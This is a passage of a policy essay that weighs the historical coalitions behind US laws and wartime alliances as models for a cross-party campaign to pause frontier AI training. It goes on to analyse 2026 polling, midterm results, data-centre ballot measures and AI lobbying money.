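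A second argument was about prisons. State officials warned that inmates would flood the courts with claims, and Senator Harry Reid of Nevada proposed an amendment to exclude prisoners. Prisoners were the least popular group the coalition was trying to help, and most of its members would have lost nothing by dropping them. The coalition kept them in, and the Senate rejected Reid's amendment.

The House passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act without a recorded vote in May 1993. The Senate passed it by 97 to 3 on 27 October, and President Clinton signed it on 16 November. The act forbids the government from substantially burdening anyone's religious practice, even through a general rule, unless the burden is the "least restrictive means" of serving a compelling interest.

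The Act does not name any practice that it protects. It didn't even settle the question of peyote, which Congress dealt with in a separate law the following year. The allies had agreed on a principle and left judges to work out what it required. Cass Sunstein contrasts this kind of agreement with judges' agreement on particular cases. The allies could all support the Act because it left its requirements open, and they later fell out for the same reason.

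In June 1997 the Supreme Court held in *City of Boerne v. Flores* that Congress had no power to impose the Act on states and cities. The coalition reunited to write a replacement, the Religious Liberty Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in 1998. By then the allies had seen landlords in several states refuse to rent to unmarried couples on religious grounds. In January 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with two such landlords in Alaska, though a larger panel later threw the decision out. About ten states also banned workplace discrimination against gay people, and an employer might claim a religious exemption from those laws.

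The ACLU asked for a clause to stop landlords and companies from using the bill as a defense against civil-rights claims. Religious conservatives refused because the clause would have required courts to rule against religious objectors in such cases, whatever the facts. The ACLU then withdrew its support. Some home-schooling conservatives also opposed the bill because it relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce, and they disliked treating worship as trade. In July 1999 the House rejected an amendment to protect civil-rights laws and passed the bill by 306 to 118, but the Senate never passed it.

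Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy, who had led the Senate campaign in 1993, then proposed a narrower bill. Their Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act covers only zoning decisions and people in prisons and other state institutions. Claims of this kind, such as a mosque's application for planning permission or a prisoner's request for a kosher meal, rarely threaten a tenant's civil rights. Nobody opposed the bill, and both houses passed it without a recorded vote on 27 July 2000, a little over a year after a broader bill had split the coalition. Clinton signed it in September.

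The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 still binds the federal government. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it excused Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with evangelical owners, from paying for some kinds of contraception for its employees. The following year the ACLU, which had helped to pass the law, announced that it could no longer support it. Some Democrats have since tried to narrow the Act, but they have never had the votes. The coalition had ended, but one former member could still use the law against the other, and the difficulty of passing anything in Congress protected the law from change.

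The partners behind the 1993 Act disagreed on particulars and still won almost every vote in the Senate. This counts against the condition proposed earlier, that partners in a durable alliance must agree on particulars to pass a law. Supporters of an AI pause could likewise ban "unsafe" frontier training and let a regulator or a court decide what that means, which would probably attract more votes. But judges could apply the 1993 Act one case at a time over decades, whereas a company needs to know from the first day whether it may start a training run, so the partners would quarrel over the meaning of "unsafe" much sooner.

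### Criminal justice: different reasons, detailed terms

Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, went to prison in 1974 for obstructing justice. He came out an evangelical and founded Prison Fellowship, a ministry to prisoners. For years it was one of the few conservative groups with much sympathy for prisoners. Other conservatives wanted to spend less on prisons. In 2007 Texas expected to need 17,000 more prison beds at a cost of about $2 billion, and its Republican legislature put $241 million into treatment and supervision instead. A conservative campaign called Right on Crime began in Texas in 2010 and argued that prisons were another government programme that cost too much and achieved too little. Libertarians, including the businessmen Charles and David Koch, objected that the country had too many criminal laws.

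Progressives objected instead to the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine. Until 2010, a person caught with five grams of crack faced the same five-year minimum sentence as one caught with 500 grams of powder, and most people convicted of crack offenses were Black. Congress cut the ratio from 100:1 to 18:1 that year, but the change didn't help people already in prison.

These groups had first worked together on smaller laws, including one against prison rape in 2003 and one in 2008 that paid for help with jobs and housing for people leaving prison. In February 2015, before they had agreed on a larger bill, some of them formed the Coalition for Public Safety. It included Koch Industries, the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist's organisation, the ACLU and the Center for American Progress, a Democratic research group.

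The first attempt failed. In October 2015, senators from both parties introduced the Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act, which would have shortened mandatory sentences. House Republicans and the Kochs also wanted to require prosecutors to prove criminal intent in more cases, but the Obama administration thought this would let off companies that polluted rivers or sold unsafe food. Senate Republicans disagreed among themselves about the sentencing changes, and their leader, Mitch McConnell, never brought the bill to a vote.

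In May 2018 the House passed a smaller bill, the First Step Act, by 360 to 59. It offered prisoners more training and earlier release to home confinement, but it did not change sentences. Progressives disagreed about the bill. The activist Van Jones's group supported it, while the ACLU and the Democratic senators Dick Durbin and Cory Booker opposed it, partly because they thought Congress would never return to sentencing after passing it.

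The opponents held out and got more when Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Judiciary Committee, added sentencing changes in the autumn. The new bill cut the minimum for a second serious drug offence from 20 years to 15 and replaced mandatory life for a third with 25 years. It also let people sentenced under the old crack rules ask a judge for a shorter term. In return, progressives accepted that most of the new sentences would not apply to people already serving the old ones, and that prisoners convicted of any of nearly 70 kinds of offence could not earn early release. Senator Ted Cruz changed his vote to yes after his amendment added offences to that list.

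Trump had been sceptical. His son-in-law Jared Kushner, whose father had been to prison, spent months persuading him and arranged for Kim Kardashian and friendly television hosts to help. Trump endorsed the bill in November. The Senate passed it by 87 to 12 on 18 December 2018, with all twelve no votes coming from Republicans. The House passed it by 358 to 36 two days later, and Trump signed it on 21 December.

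Trump now rejects an AI pause, so it matters how he came to support sentencing reform. Jared Kushner, whom he trusted, argued for it in private, police organisations made it politically safer by backing it, and he could support the bill without breaking any promise to his voters. Campaigners for a pause might find someone with similar influence, but Trump has tied himself to the AI industry's success far more publicly than he ever did to long sentences for crack offences.

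Opponents of research cloning had also refused a weaker bill, but their rivals would not accept a stronger one, and no ban passed. Durbin and Booker's refusal worked because enough Republicans were willing to accept the stronger version, which gave the two sides room to bargain. Campaigners considering whether to reject a weak AI law should therefore first find out whether the people offering it would accept anything stronger.

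### After the First Step Act

In the first year, more than 3,000 people left federal prison because officials recalculated their credit for good behaviour, and more than 2,000 got shorter sentences for crack offences. The allies had less control over what happened next. Congress had authorised $75 million a year for the programmes, but Trump's next budget proposal included only $14 million. Federal prosecutors opposed many prisoners' requests for shorter sentences. In 2024 the Supreme Court read one of the Act's exemptions narrowly, in a case about the meaning of the word "and". Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, wrote the dissent, and two liberal justices joined him.

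Murders rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020. The First Step Act contributed almost nothing to the increase, since federal prisons hold only about an eighth of American prisoners and murders rose in places with every kind of policy. Even so, showing sympathy for prisoners became politically riskier for Republicans. Ron DeSantis voted for the House version of the bill in May 2018, but when he ran against Trump for the presidential nomination in 2023, he called the Act "a jailbreak bill" and promised to repeal it. Democrats grew more cautious too. In March 2023 most Democratic senators voted with the Republicans to stop Washington, DC, from rewriting its criminal code.

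The alliance on criminal justice reform can still pass some legislation. In 2024 Congress passed a law for independent inspections of federal prisons. A 2021 bill to end the remaining difference between crack and powder cocaine sentences passed the House 361 to 66, but the Senate never took it up. Inspections are easier to defend than shorter sentences when voters are worried about crime, much as religious exemptions limited to zoning and prisons were easier to defend than a general right to exemptions.

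### Enemies who fought on the same side

A pause that also bound China would require an alliance between states, and some campaigners look to wartime alliances as a model. *The Coalition* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven military alliances between rivals, from the Greek cities that fought Persia to the states that fought the Islamic State. It argues that rivals can set aside old grievances when a threat is serious enough. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Hitler together without trusting each other, so by this argument the United States and China might jointly stop the development of superintelligence if both thought it could destroy them. MIRI prefers this comparison to nuclear nonproliferation, which mainly keeps weapons from spreading to more countries and to terrorists, because it wants to stop everyone, including the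 superpowers, from building superintelligence.

MIRI concedes that "coalitions only last so long as their threat does," and several wartime coalitions broke down or weakened after victory. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin three years after Germany surrendered, and the Western allies formed NATO against it the next spring. China's Nationalists and Communists returned to full civil war in 1946. Turkey attacked Kurdish forces in Syria in October 2019, seven months after the Islamic State lost its last territory there. Britain and France stayed at peace after beating Russia in the Crimean War, but within three years the British were building forts against a French invasion.

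Some of these alliances broke up even sooner. Venice and Spain defeated the Ottoman fleet at Lepanto in 1571, but in 1573 Venice made a separate peace and gave up Cyprus, although the Ottomans were as dangerous as before. Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, while both sides were still at war with Japan. A common threat therefore does not guarantee that partners will stay together until it has passed.

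The best results of these alliances were often the institutions that the partners set up before they split. Forty-four countries agreed on the International Monetary Fund at Bretton Woods in July 1944, and the Allies wrote the United Nations Charter before Japan surrendered. Both the Fund and the United Nations survived the Cold War, though the Soviet Union sent delegates to Bretton Woods and then never joined the Fund. If an AI alliance needs an international inspector, its members would do well to set one up while they still fear the technology.

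MIRI admits that superintelligence may not look like a clear enemy, an external one, or one that anybody can defeat. The lack of an external enemy is probably the worst of these difficulties. Either the United States or China might hope to gain a great deal by secretly training the forbidden system, whereas Athens could not have gained anything by secretly building a Persian army. The end of the threat would also be hard to recognise, because a halt on superintelligence has no equivalent of the day Germany surrendered. People would also become less frightened the longer the halt worked.

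### The cases side by side

The dates in the table depend on what counts as the start of an alliance. The table starts the criminal justice alliance with Right on Crime in 2010 and the repeal alliance in 1918, when the main opponents of Prohibition first organised.

| Alliance | Demand | Did partners share reasons? | Years from formation to law | What ended or narrowed it | Did the law survive? |
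|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Ban on making and selling alcohol | No, and some contradicted each other | 26 (1893–1919) | Harsh terms, hostility to immigrants, crime, lost taxes | No, repealed in 1933 |
| Repeal | End of the national ban | No | 15 (1918–1933) | Victory | Yes |
| Religious freedom, 1993 | Strict test for laws that burden religion | They shared a principle but not its applications | 3 (1990–1993) | Dispute over civil-rights laws | Yes, but only against the federal government |
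| Religious freedom, 2000 | The same test for zoning and prisons | Mostly | 3 (1997–2000) | Already narrow | Yes |
| Criminal justice | Shorter federal sentences and help after release | No | 8 (2010–2018) | Rising murders, return of "law and order" | Yes |
| Allies against Germany | Military victory | No | No law | Victory | The United Nations and the Monetary Fund did |

Whether these laws survived may have depended on who had to obey them. Prohibition required tens of millions of people to give up alcohol, which they enjoyed, and they could evade the law by making their own at home. The religious freedom and sentencing laws mostly gave instructions to officials and judges. Shared reasons don't seem to decide whether a law survives, since the partners in the criminal justice alliance had very different reasons and their law is still in force. Strong legal protection doesn't seem to decide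 it either, because Prohibition was in the Constitution and is the only one of these laws that Congress and the states repealed.

By this reasoning, a pause on frontier training looks fairly safe at first, because it would bind only a handful of companies. But as training methods improved, the government would have to lower the computing threshold, and the pause would become more like Prohibition, until inspectors had reason to check ordinary people's computers.

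### The alliances nobody wrote about

All the domestic alliances in the table passed a law, which is why they are in the history books. An alliance that broke up after two meetings leaves few records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents try to form 100 alliances, five pass a law, and historians write about those five and five of the failures. A reader would conclude that half of such alliances succeed, when the true figure is one in twenty.

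The list of wartime alliances has the same fault, since it leaves out the alliances that rivals needed but failed to form. In August 1939 British and French officers were in Moscow to negotiate a military pact against Germany. The talks collapsed, and Stalin signed an agreement with Hitler instead. The same threat brought Britain and the Soviet Union together two years later, but by then Germany had conquered France and invaded Russia. The Greek example is also weaker than it sounds. The victory monument at Delphi names 31 states that fought Persia, out of several hundred Greek states, and Thebes fought on the Persian side.

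Leaving failed alliances out of the record distorts explanations of success as well as estimates of its likelihood. The Anti-Saloon League stuck to a single issue and won, but that is a weak reason for campaigners for a pause to do the same if dozens of forgotten groups were equally disciplined and got nowhere. There is some evidence that the League's focus helped, because the Prohibition Party had the same aim in the same years but a long list of other policies, and it did much worse. However, the party also had to compete as a third party.

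News coverage can also bias the sample toward failures. Reporters write about alliances that collapse in public, as Humans First did after less than two months, and ignore those where staff from opposing groups quietly agree on a paragraph every year. Researchers could correct for both biases by starting with a complete list, such as every bill in one Congress whose first sponsors came from opposite wings of the two parties, and finding out what happened to each. Until somebody does this, campaigners can't use the cases here to estimate how likely an alliance for a pause is to win. The cases are better evidence of what happens to allies after a victory, because all of these alliances won.

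## Can the cause stay cross-party after the 2026 elections?

Campaigners cannot reliably estimate from history whether the cause will stay cross-party, but they have plenty of evidence from 2026 about their own support. Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly that autumn, and on 3 November Democrats who had attacked the technology companies won offices their party had not held for decades. To enact a pause over Trump's veto, about forty Republican legislators would still have to defy him. They are less likely to do so if their voters come to see a pause as a Democratic cause.

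### What voters say they want

In the Future of Life Institute's March poll, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, which is the institute's own demand. The condition makes the prohibition hard to oppose, because anyone who does seems to want superintelligence before it is safe. The institute had found similar views among 2,000 adults a few months earlier, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

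Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, got almost the same result in September when it asked about Sanders and Casar's bill. Common Dreams reports that 68 per cent supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. In a real campaign, opponents would spend heavily telling voters about 20-year prison sentences and Chinese competition, and some of that support would probably disappear.

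Voters tend to choose a milder option when pollsters offer one. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made respondents choose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute's longer write-up, *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), concludes that most voters prefer safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

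Other independent pollsters have mostly asked about the speed of AI development and about regulation. The table includes results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), an AP-NORC poll reported in the Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

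| Pollster or sponsor | Date in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | 1,330 adults | Federal regulation so far | 65% say "too little" |
| Future of Life Institute | March | 1,004 likely voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until proven safe | 69% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards against each alternative | Standards always win |
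| CBS News/YouGov | September | 2,051 adults | Slowing or stopping AI | Slow it; very few say stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September | 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Data for Progress | September | Over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders and Casar pause and ban | 68% in favour |
| AP-NORC | September | Adults | Pace of development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

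These answers are consistent. Someone may accept a ban when a pollster asks about nothing else, yet prefer mandatory safety standards when the poll also offers them. Congress will have milder bills to choose from, so the polls that offered alternatives are probably a better guide to what a legislator could safely support.

Wording also affects answers about China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent said it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the world, and 23 per cent said the opposite. CBS News found that most people think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Voters seem to want both safety and a lead over China, so a pause would be easier to defend if it came with a promise to hold China back as well.

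Republicans and Democrats are still fairly close. Majorities in both parties told Annenberg that the government had done too little. A later Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, found that 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. That 19-point gap is probably real, though smaller gaps can arise by chance. The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole sample, which implies about 7 points for a party with 350 respondents and about 10 for the difference between two such parties.

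The gap between the parties seems to depend on the subject. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit concerned about AI, says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Data centres divide the parties more. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026), by researchers who surveyed 1,000 adults in August, reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed having one in their community. Campaigners who recruit people through opposition to data centres may therefore make their cause look more Democratic than it needs to.

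### Why agreement is not the same as votes

Salience is how much an issue affects people's votes, as distinct from their opinion on it. People can believe AI is dangerous and still worry more about losing their jobs. In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 per cent of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind at risk, and 84 per cent saw it as a threat to American workers. In the 2025 poll that Transformer cited, extinction came last among people's worries about AI.

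Polls give different impressions of how much AI and data centres mattered to voters in the 2026 elections. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a "major" factor. But the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which less than 1 per cent named them as the most important issue in their vote.

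The exit poll let voters call half a dozen issues major, whereas the October poll asked for only one. Cato adds that AI and data centres ranked tenth out of eleven issues among voters in a Gallup poll, ahead of only climate change. Cato opposes most AI regulation, so it has a reason to play the issue down. But the Center for AI Safety, which wants regulation, also acknowledges in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement than AI.

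The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so the 56 per cent includes people thinking only of their electricity bills. People who called the issue a major factor may not have changed their vote because of it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

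Researchers writing in The Conversation found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic. Among opponents, 48 per cent planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for a Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party loyalty, ideology and demographics. But some opponents may have turned against data centres because a Democrat they already liked was campaigning against the centres.

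### Forty results out of 41

The most widely quoted result of the election is that voters backed limits on data centres in nearly every local measure. Totals differ because reports count different things. The latest complete count for 3 November, in the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), lists 41 measures in ten states, with voters favouring new limits in 40. The larger figure of 46 out of 47 appears to come from Ballotpedia, an election encyclopaedia. Its tally covers all of 2026, according to Chen's *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion* (2026). A consultancy's count for November, reported in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), has 44 restrictions approved and one rejected.

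Every count shows that voters favoured restrictions on data centres, but the measures were often modest. Many in the Midwest apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on local measures in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, with 77 per cent for restrictions. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. The vote total is small compared with the more than 100 million Americans who usually vote in midterm elections, and the towns that voted on data centres were mostly places where somebody already objected to one.

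David Krueger, a computer scientist who founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that these voters want a pause on AI development itself, which goes further than the measures offered. The August survey is evidence against this. When the researchers asked people to explain their views on data centres, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their bills, while 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry. Krueger also cites polls that asked about a pause directly, and these are stronger evidence for his view.

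The exceptions suggest that a company can win over some opponents. In Harwood, North Dakota, about three-quarters of roughly 430 voters rejected a measure meant to slow such projects. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* reports that the mayor and the chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure, and that a councillor feared losing the tax revenue.

On 1 December, Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre already under construction. About 65 per cent of roughly 1,000 voters approved them, according to the Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer had recently given $150,000 to local schools. Debra Hobbs, a former Republican legislator who had helped force the vote, thought such spending had helped persuade people.

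### Money in a wave year

Two groups of political committees spent heavily on opposing sides of AI regulation. Public First, which Anthropic and its chief executive support, says it spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and other technology investors fund, spent at least $54 million to promote light federal rules. Both totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The exact amounts are uncertain, because ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on Politico, gives $44.4 million for pro-regulation groups and $27.9 million for the industry's side.

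Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not mean its money was more effective. Neither group can claim much credit for the November results. By late October, the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending on contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in HR NEWS (2026).

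The most expensive fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent around $15 million for him. Bores lost by about four points, but his opponent also had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The industry's campaign against Bores also brought him national attention. Employees at OpenAI protested, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

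The effect of AI on the general election is hard to isolate because voters angry with Trump over prices or corruption helped every Democrat. Public First supports candidates from both parties, and in such a year its Democrats would have tended to win and its Republicans to lose even if AI had not been an issue. According to ynet, Democrats won four Republican-held districts where the safety campaign concentrated its efforts. Democrats also won many districts where the campaign did nothing.

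Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had called for a federal moratorium on data centres, including 17 who took a seat from the other party. They counted only winners, so their figures don't show how often such candidates won. The Democrats gained about 45 House seats and nine in the Senate, which suggests that most of their gains came from candidates who had not called for a moratorium. A better test would be whether Democrats who campaigned on AI improved more on the party's previous result than Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

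Republicans who changed their position on data centres had mixed results. Kelly Ayotte, the governor of New Hampshire, adopted the call for a data-centre moratorium and won re-election. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new permits and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, also turned against data centres, but both lost. Only a year earlier, Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". Voters may have found Ayotte more believable, or they may have re-elected her for other reasons.

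### How a cause becomes partisan

Vouching works because people trust familiar leaders, but that trust can also turn a cause partisan. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that questioned the same people more than once and found that voters often pick a politician first and then adopt that politician's position on an issue. When the parties' leaders take opposite sides and keep repeating their positions, their followers' views tend to move apart.

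Climate change shows how far the parties can move apart on an issue. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright's *A Widening Gap* (2008) compares them using Gallup polls. In 1997, 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans said that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 the figures were 76 and 42 per cent. The scientific evidence had grown stronger, but Republican leaders had turned against restrictions on emissions.

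Some of the same conditions exist for AI. ynet reports that 659 Democratic campaign advertisements mentioned data centres in this election cycle, up from none between 2020 and 2024. Trump said that people who want to live in "squalor" should do without data centres. The industry's donors may also be moving towards one party. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder whom Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give to the group again.

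Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow partisanship. Both polls date from September, before most of the campaign advertising and before the Democrats' victory. The share of voters who thought AI could put humankind at risk was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, although Trump had called the danger a hoax between those dates. The total could have stayed stable because Republicans became less worried while Democrats became more worried. Pollsters will need to publish answers to the same question by party for several years before anyone can rule this out.

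### What happened to the anti-war movement

People can also keep their opinion but stop acting on it, as many Democrats in the anti-war movement did once their party held the presidency. The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas measured their departure in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). Between January 2007 and December 2009, they surveyed 5,398 people at 27 demonstrations, mostly against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and asked about their party loyalties and reasons for coming. They also interviewed movement leaders.

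Democrats fell from 37 per cent of the demonstrators in January 2009, the month Barack Obama became president, to 19 per cent that November, while members of third parties rose from 16 to 34 per cent. Turnout also fell, from tens of thousands at the largest marches of 2007 to a few thousand at well-attended ones in late 2009.

Heaney and Rojas concluded that many of these Democrats had been marching against George W. Bush as well as the wars. The wars continued under Obama, who kept most of the troops in Iraq throughout 2009 and sent tens of thousands more to Afghanistan.

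Protesters may have had other reasons to stop. American deaths in Iraq fell from about 900 in 2007 to about 150 in 2009, and Bush had already agreed to withdraw by the end of 2011. People were also losing jobs in a severe recession, and activists get tired. The winding down of the Iraq war is a less convincing explanation because the movement also opposed the war in Afghanistan, which was getting worse.

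The surveys also sampled different people at each event, so some demonstrators may have kept coming but stopped calling themselves Democrats. Nor can departing Democrats account for the whole decline in crowd size. If half of a crowd of 100 had been Democrats and only Democrats had left, their share would have fallen to 19 per cent once the crowd had shrunk to about 62. The real crowds shrank far more, so many independents and members of third parties must have left too. Heaney and Rojas argue that the Democrats' departure also broke up the broad coalitions behind the large marches, which may explain some of the other losses.

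Their surveys began two months after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2006 midterms. Large marches continued while Bush was in office, and Democratic participation fell steeply only after Obama replaced him. If supporters of a pause behave the same way, the Democrats' victory in November 2026 will not lead many Democrats to drop out while Trump is president. A Democratic president taking office in January 2029 might, particularly one whom supporters trusted to keep a promise to be careful with AI.

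Under a Democratic president, populist conservatives would have the opposite incentives. Bannon could attack the administration's AI policy without contradicting Trump, and listeners who now resent his sharing a stage with Sanders might like hearing him criticize a Democrat. The movement could then gain Republican support while losing Democratic support, and never have enough of both at once.

### Democrats without an agreed plan

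The Democrats were divided over AI long before they won. In December 2025, Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) described possible presidential candidates taking conflicting positions, with some wanting to beat China and bring data-centre jobs to their states. A few weeks later, advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, that the heads of his new AI commission were too close to the industry, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). By August 2026 the party still had no agreed vision for AI, Axios reported in *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026).

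Winning so many seats has probably made agreement harder, because the new members come from very different places. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe several camps:

- Progressives around Sanders want moratoriums, protection for workers and new taxes.
- Business-friendly Democrats prefer pacing to a ban, and agreements that share a data centre's benefits with its neighbours to a freeze on construction.
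- Some want to begin with rules that most people already accept, such as disclosure by frontier companies and limits on addictive features for children.
- Others have adopted the safety groups' demands for independent audits and controls on chip exports.

Many newcomers belong to none of these groups yet. A party insider told Irwin and colleagues that there was no plan, "just various tribes warring in the dark".

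Safety campaigners have sometimes backed progressives' opponents. Public First was a major backer of Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-leads Jeffries's commission and narrowly beat a progressive in her primary. Leading the Future's Democratic arm intervened in 15 of the party's primaries, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Legislators backed by either network now have to work with colleagues who ran against both.

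Even Sanders's camp may not keep supporting a halt for the reasons he gives. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, when he and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data-centre bill, he spoke at length about extinction, while she used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. She later supported the bill to ban superintelligence. But Sanders is 85, and the cause might look different under a leader who cares most about those other problems.

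These divisions affect Republicans too. If the progressives prevail, their bills will probably include taxes and labour rules that no Republican could defend to voters at home. If the business-friendly members prevail, Republicans may well join them, but the resulting law would be much weaker than a pause. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would pass a weak law before the new Congress met. One possibility was a bill that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, though they seemed a long way from a deal.

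### Republicans with Trump still in office

The Republicans whom campaigners must now persuade are, on average, more exposed to Trump's anger than those who lost in November. Most of them hold safer seats, where a primary challenger endorsed by Trump is a greater danger than a Democrat, whereas most of those who lost held competitive seats and needed independents. The party's heavy losses still give the remaining Republicans a reason to reconsider an unpopular position.

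Republican politicians who back a pause can point to concern among their own voters. A third of Republicans told Reuters/Ipsos that the administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, and about half oppose a data centre near their homes. A challenger could still accuse a Republican of siding with Sanders against the president, and that accusation would be easier to explain in a short advertisement than a computing threshold.

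So far, Republicans who have departed from Trump's position have mostly done so on smaller measures than a pause on frontier training. Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, backed state AI regulation although Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who will chair the House committee responsible for much technology law until January, says he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Ayotte's moratorium was on data centres, not frontier training.

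Republicans who want to go further need an answer about China. Krueger and 26 researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Smuggling these new chips to China would not help anyone there train a better system. The researchers estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips. That estimate comes from people who want a pause, and the plan would still depend on other chip-making countries.

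Wiblin's proposal would be easier for a Republican to support. He thinks the Chinese government may be stealing American companies' trained models, and suggests that Congress could require the companies to prevent this before they train more powerful ones. A Republican could present such a law as protection against China without using the word "pause". Any company that couldn't secure its models would have to stop training more powerful ones until it could.
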